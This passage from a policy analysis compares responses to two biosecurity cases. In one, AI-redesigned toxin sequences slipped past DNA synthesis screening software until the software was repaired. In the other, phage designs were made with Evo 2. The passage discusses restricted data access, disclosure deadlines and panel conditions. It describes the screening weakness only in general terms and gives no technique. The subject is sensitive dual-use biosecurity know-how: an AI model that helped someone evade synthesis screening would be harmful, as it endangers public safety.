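Before the repair, two major companies' software missed up to 100 percent of the redesigned toxins in one set, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. Beal tested 10,000 versions of a toxin on his own company's software and told *The Tech* that it caught almost nothing. After the repair, about 3 percent of dangerous sequences got through in later tests, according to a summary of Nature's *Biothreat hunters catch dangerous DNA before it gets made*.

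That is a very large improvement, though not quite a rise from 0 to 97 percent. The "up to 100 percent" figure is the worst result for one set of sequences, and the later figure may not refer to the same sequences or software. The test also measured only the software's performance, not the danger to the public. Nobody made any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic. The software may have been missing thousands of harmless molecules and a few dangerous ones. A supplier can't tell the two apart from an order, which is a good reason to catch them all.

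A panel would also have wanted to know how many harmless orders the repaired software flags by mistake, because a program could catch every toxin by flagging every order. The panel would also have asked someone outside the project to repeat the test, because the project's contributors included staff of the suppliers and software makers whose products were being tested.

The repair reached only suppliers that screen. Microsoft says companies have adopted it globally, but its *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (June 2026) acknowledged that most screening was still voluntary and uneven. The federal screening policy came five months later, more than three years after Horvitz and Wittmann found the flaw.

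### Who may see the data

*Science* rejected the first version of the paper because it was too vague to reproduce. Horvitz said he wasn't surprised, since the team had kept it vague to prevent bad actors from reproducing the work. Before publication, the team spent weeks consulting government agencies and biosecurity experts. Some wanted everything published so that other researchers could check and extend the study, while others wanted to withhold more.

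The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, manages access to the data and software, which it holds in several tiers according to how hazardous they are. Scientists who want them must give their identity, employer and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Approved users sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the service permanently.

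*Science* can now accept a paper whose most sensitive parts go only to people with a reason to see them. Microsoft believes this is the first time a leading journal has formally endorsed such an arrangement. The US advisory board that reviewed the H5N1 bird flu papers in 2012 had no such system.

The rules also sensibly allow for declassification "when risks subside", and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. But "subside" is as hard to measure as "predictably". A panel could have attached a test to it, such as making the data public once most suppliers catch 99 percent (an invented figure) of the redesigned sequences in an independent trial. Without such a test, the data will probably stay restricted by default.

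### No condition covered the flaw

None of the National Academies' four example conditions would have led to a review of the screening flaw, because all four concern viruses or other pathogens, while the flaw involved toxins and a safeguard. The committee wrote that AI tools could already design toxins that "may evade security checkpoints, such as nucleic acid synthesis screening", but it did not specify a response to this finding.

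A panel should therefore have at least one condition for when safeguards fail. It could read: if a verified screening system misses more than 5 percent of the dangerous sequences in a standard test, its maker tells the panel's chair within 48 hours and begins a repair, and the panel reassesses any restriction that relied on the system. These numbers are also invented. This condition would be much easier to measure than most, because the testers know in advance which sequences the software should catch. It would also cover flaws unrelated to AI.

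### The two responses compared

| | Phage designs | Screening flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Who noticed | The scientists who did the work, then outside experts | Microsoft researchers who went looking for it |
| Who could act | Two agencies had a recommendation to assess such models, but no known duty | Suppliers and software makers could repair their own products |
| How long it took | Six months from the committee's report to the first paper, and nearly 11 more to the journal. Unclear whether anyone assessed the risk | About 10 months to a repair, 14 to a preprint and two years to the journal |
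| What a panel would have added | A dated public finding, and a narrower next condition | An independent test, a deadline, and a rule for releasing the data |
| What a panel might have slowed | Phage research, if it had restricted first and assessed later | The repair, if it had insisted on meetings and votes |

The screening flaw got the faster and better response, although nobody had written a condition for it. The people who found it knew which companies could fix it, the companies wanted to, and a better program would solve the problem without restricting any scientist. With the phages, there was nothing to fix, but someone had to judge what a harmless success implied about more dangerous viruses. A panel is best suited to this kind of problem, though no one had a clear duty to make that judgment.

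A panel could easily have done harm by reviewing the screening flaw before it was repaired. If its rules had required a public notice, an open meeting or a published reason for starting a review, the panel would have revealed the weakness months before the repair was ready. Even a confidential review by 15 members and their staff would have increased the risk of a leak. The panel would have done better to tell one or two members, let the engineers finish the repair, and then hold its review.

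A panel could still have set a deadline. The CERT Coordination Center, which handles reports of software flaws, normally publishes them 45 days after it first contacts the maker, whether or not a repair exists. Following that rule would have been reckless here, but having no deadline was also risky, because anyone else with the same openly available tools could have found the flaw during those 10 months. A panel might have allowed six months, with one extension if the software makers could show progress.

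For phage research, the danger would have been an overcautious panel. Drug-resistant infections kill more than 35,000 people a year in the United States, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and phages are one of the more promising treatments. Holding back the paper while 15 experts debated the meaning of "predictably" would have delayed work on those treatments without making Evo 2 any less available. The panel could have avoided this delay by assessing the research while it was under way.

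Both results also came from people who wanted to act responsibly. King's team took stricter precautions than it had to, and Horvitz could reach chief executives and a White House official within weeks. A graduate student who found the same flaw might not have known whom to call, or might have posted it online to get credit. A panel that published an address for confidential reports and promised to reply within a few days would have been more useful to that student than to Microsoft.
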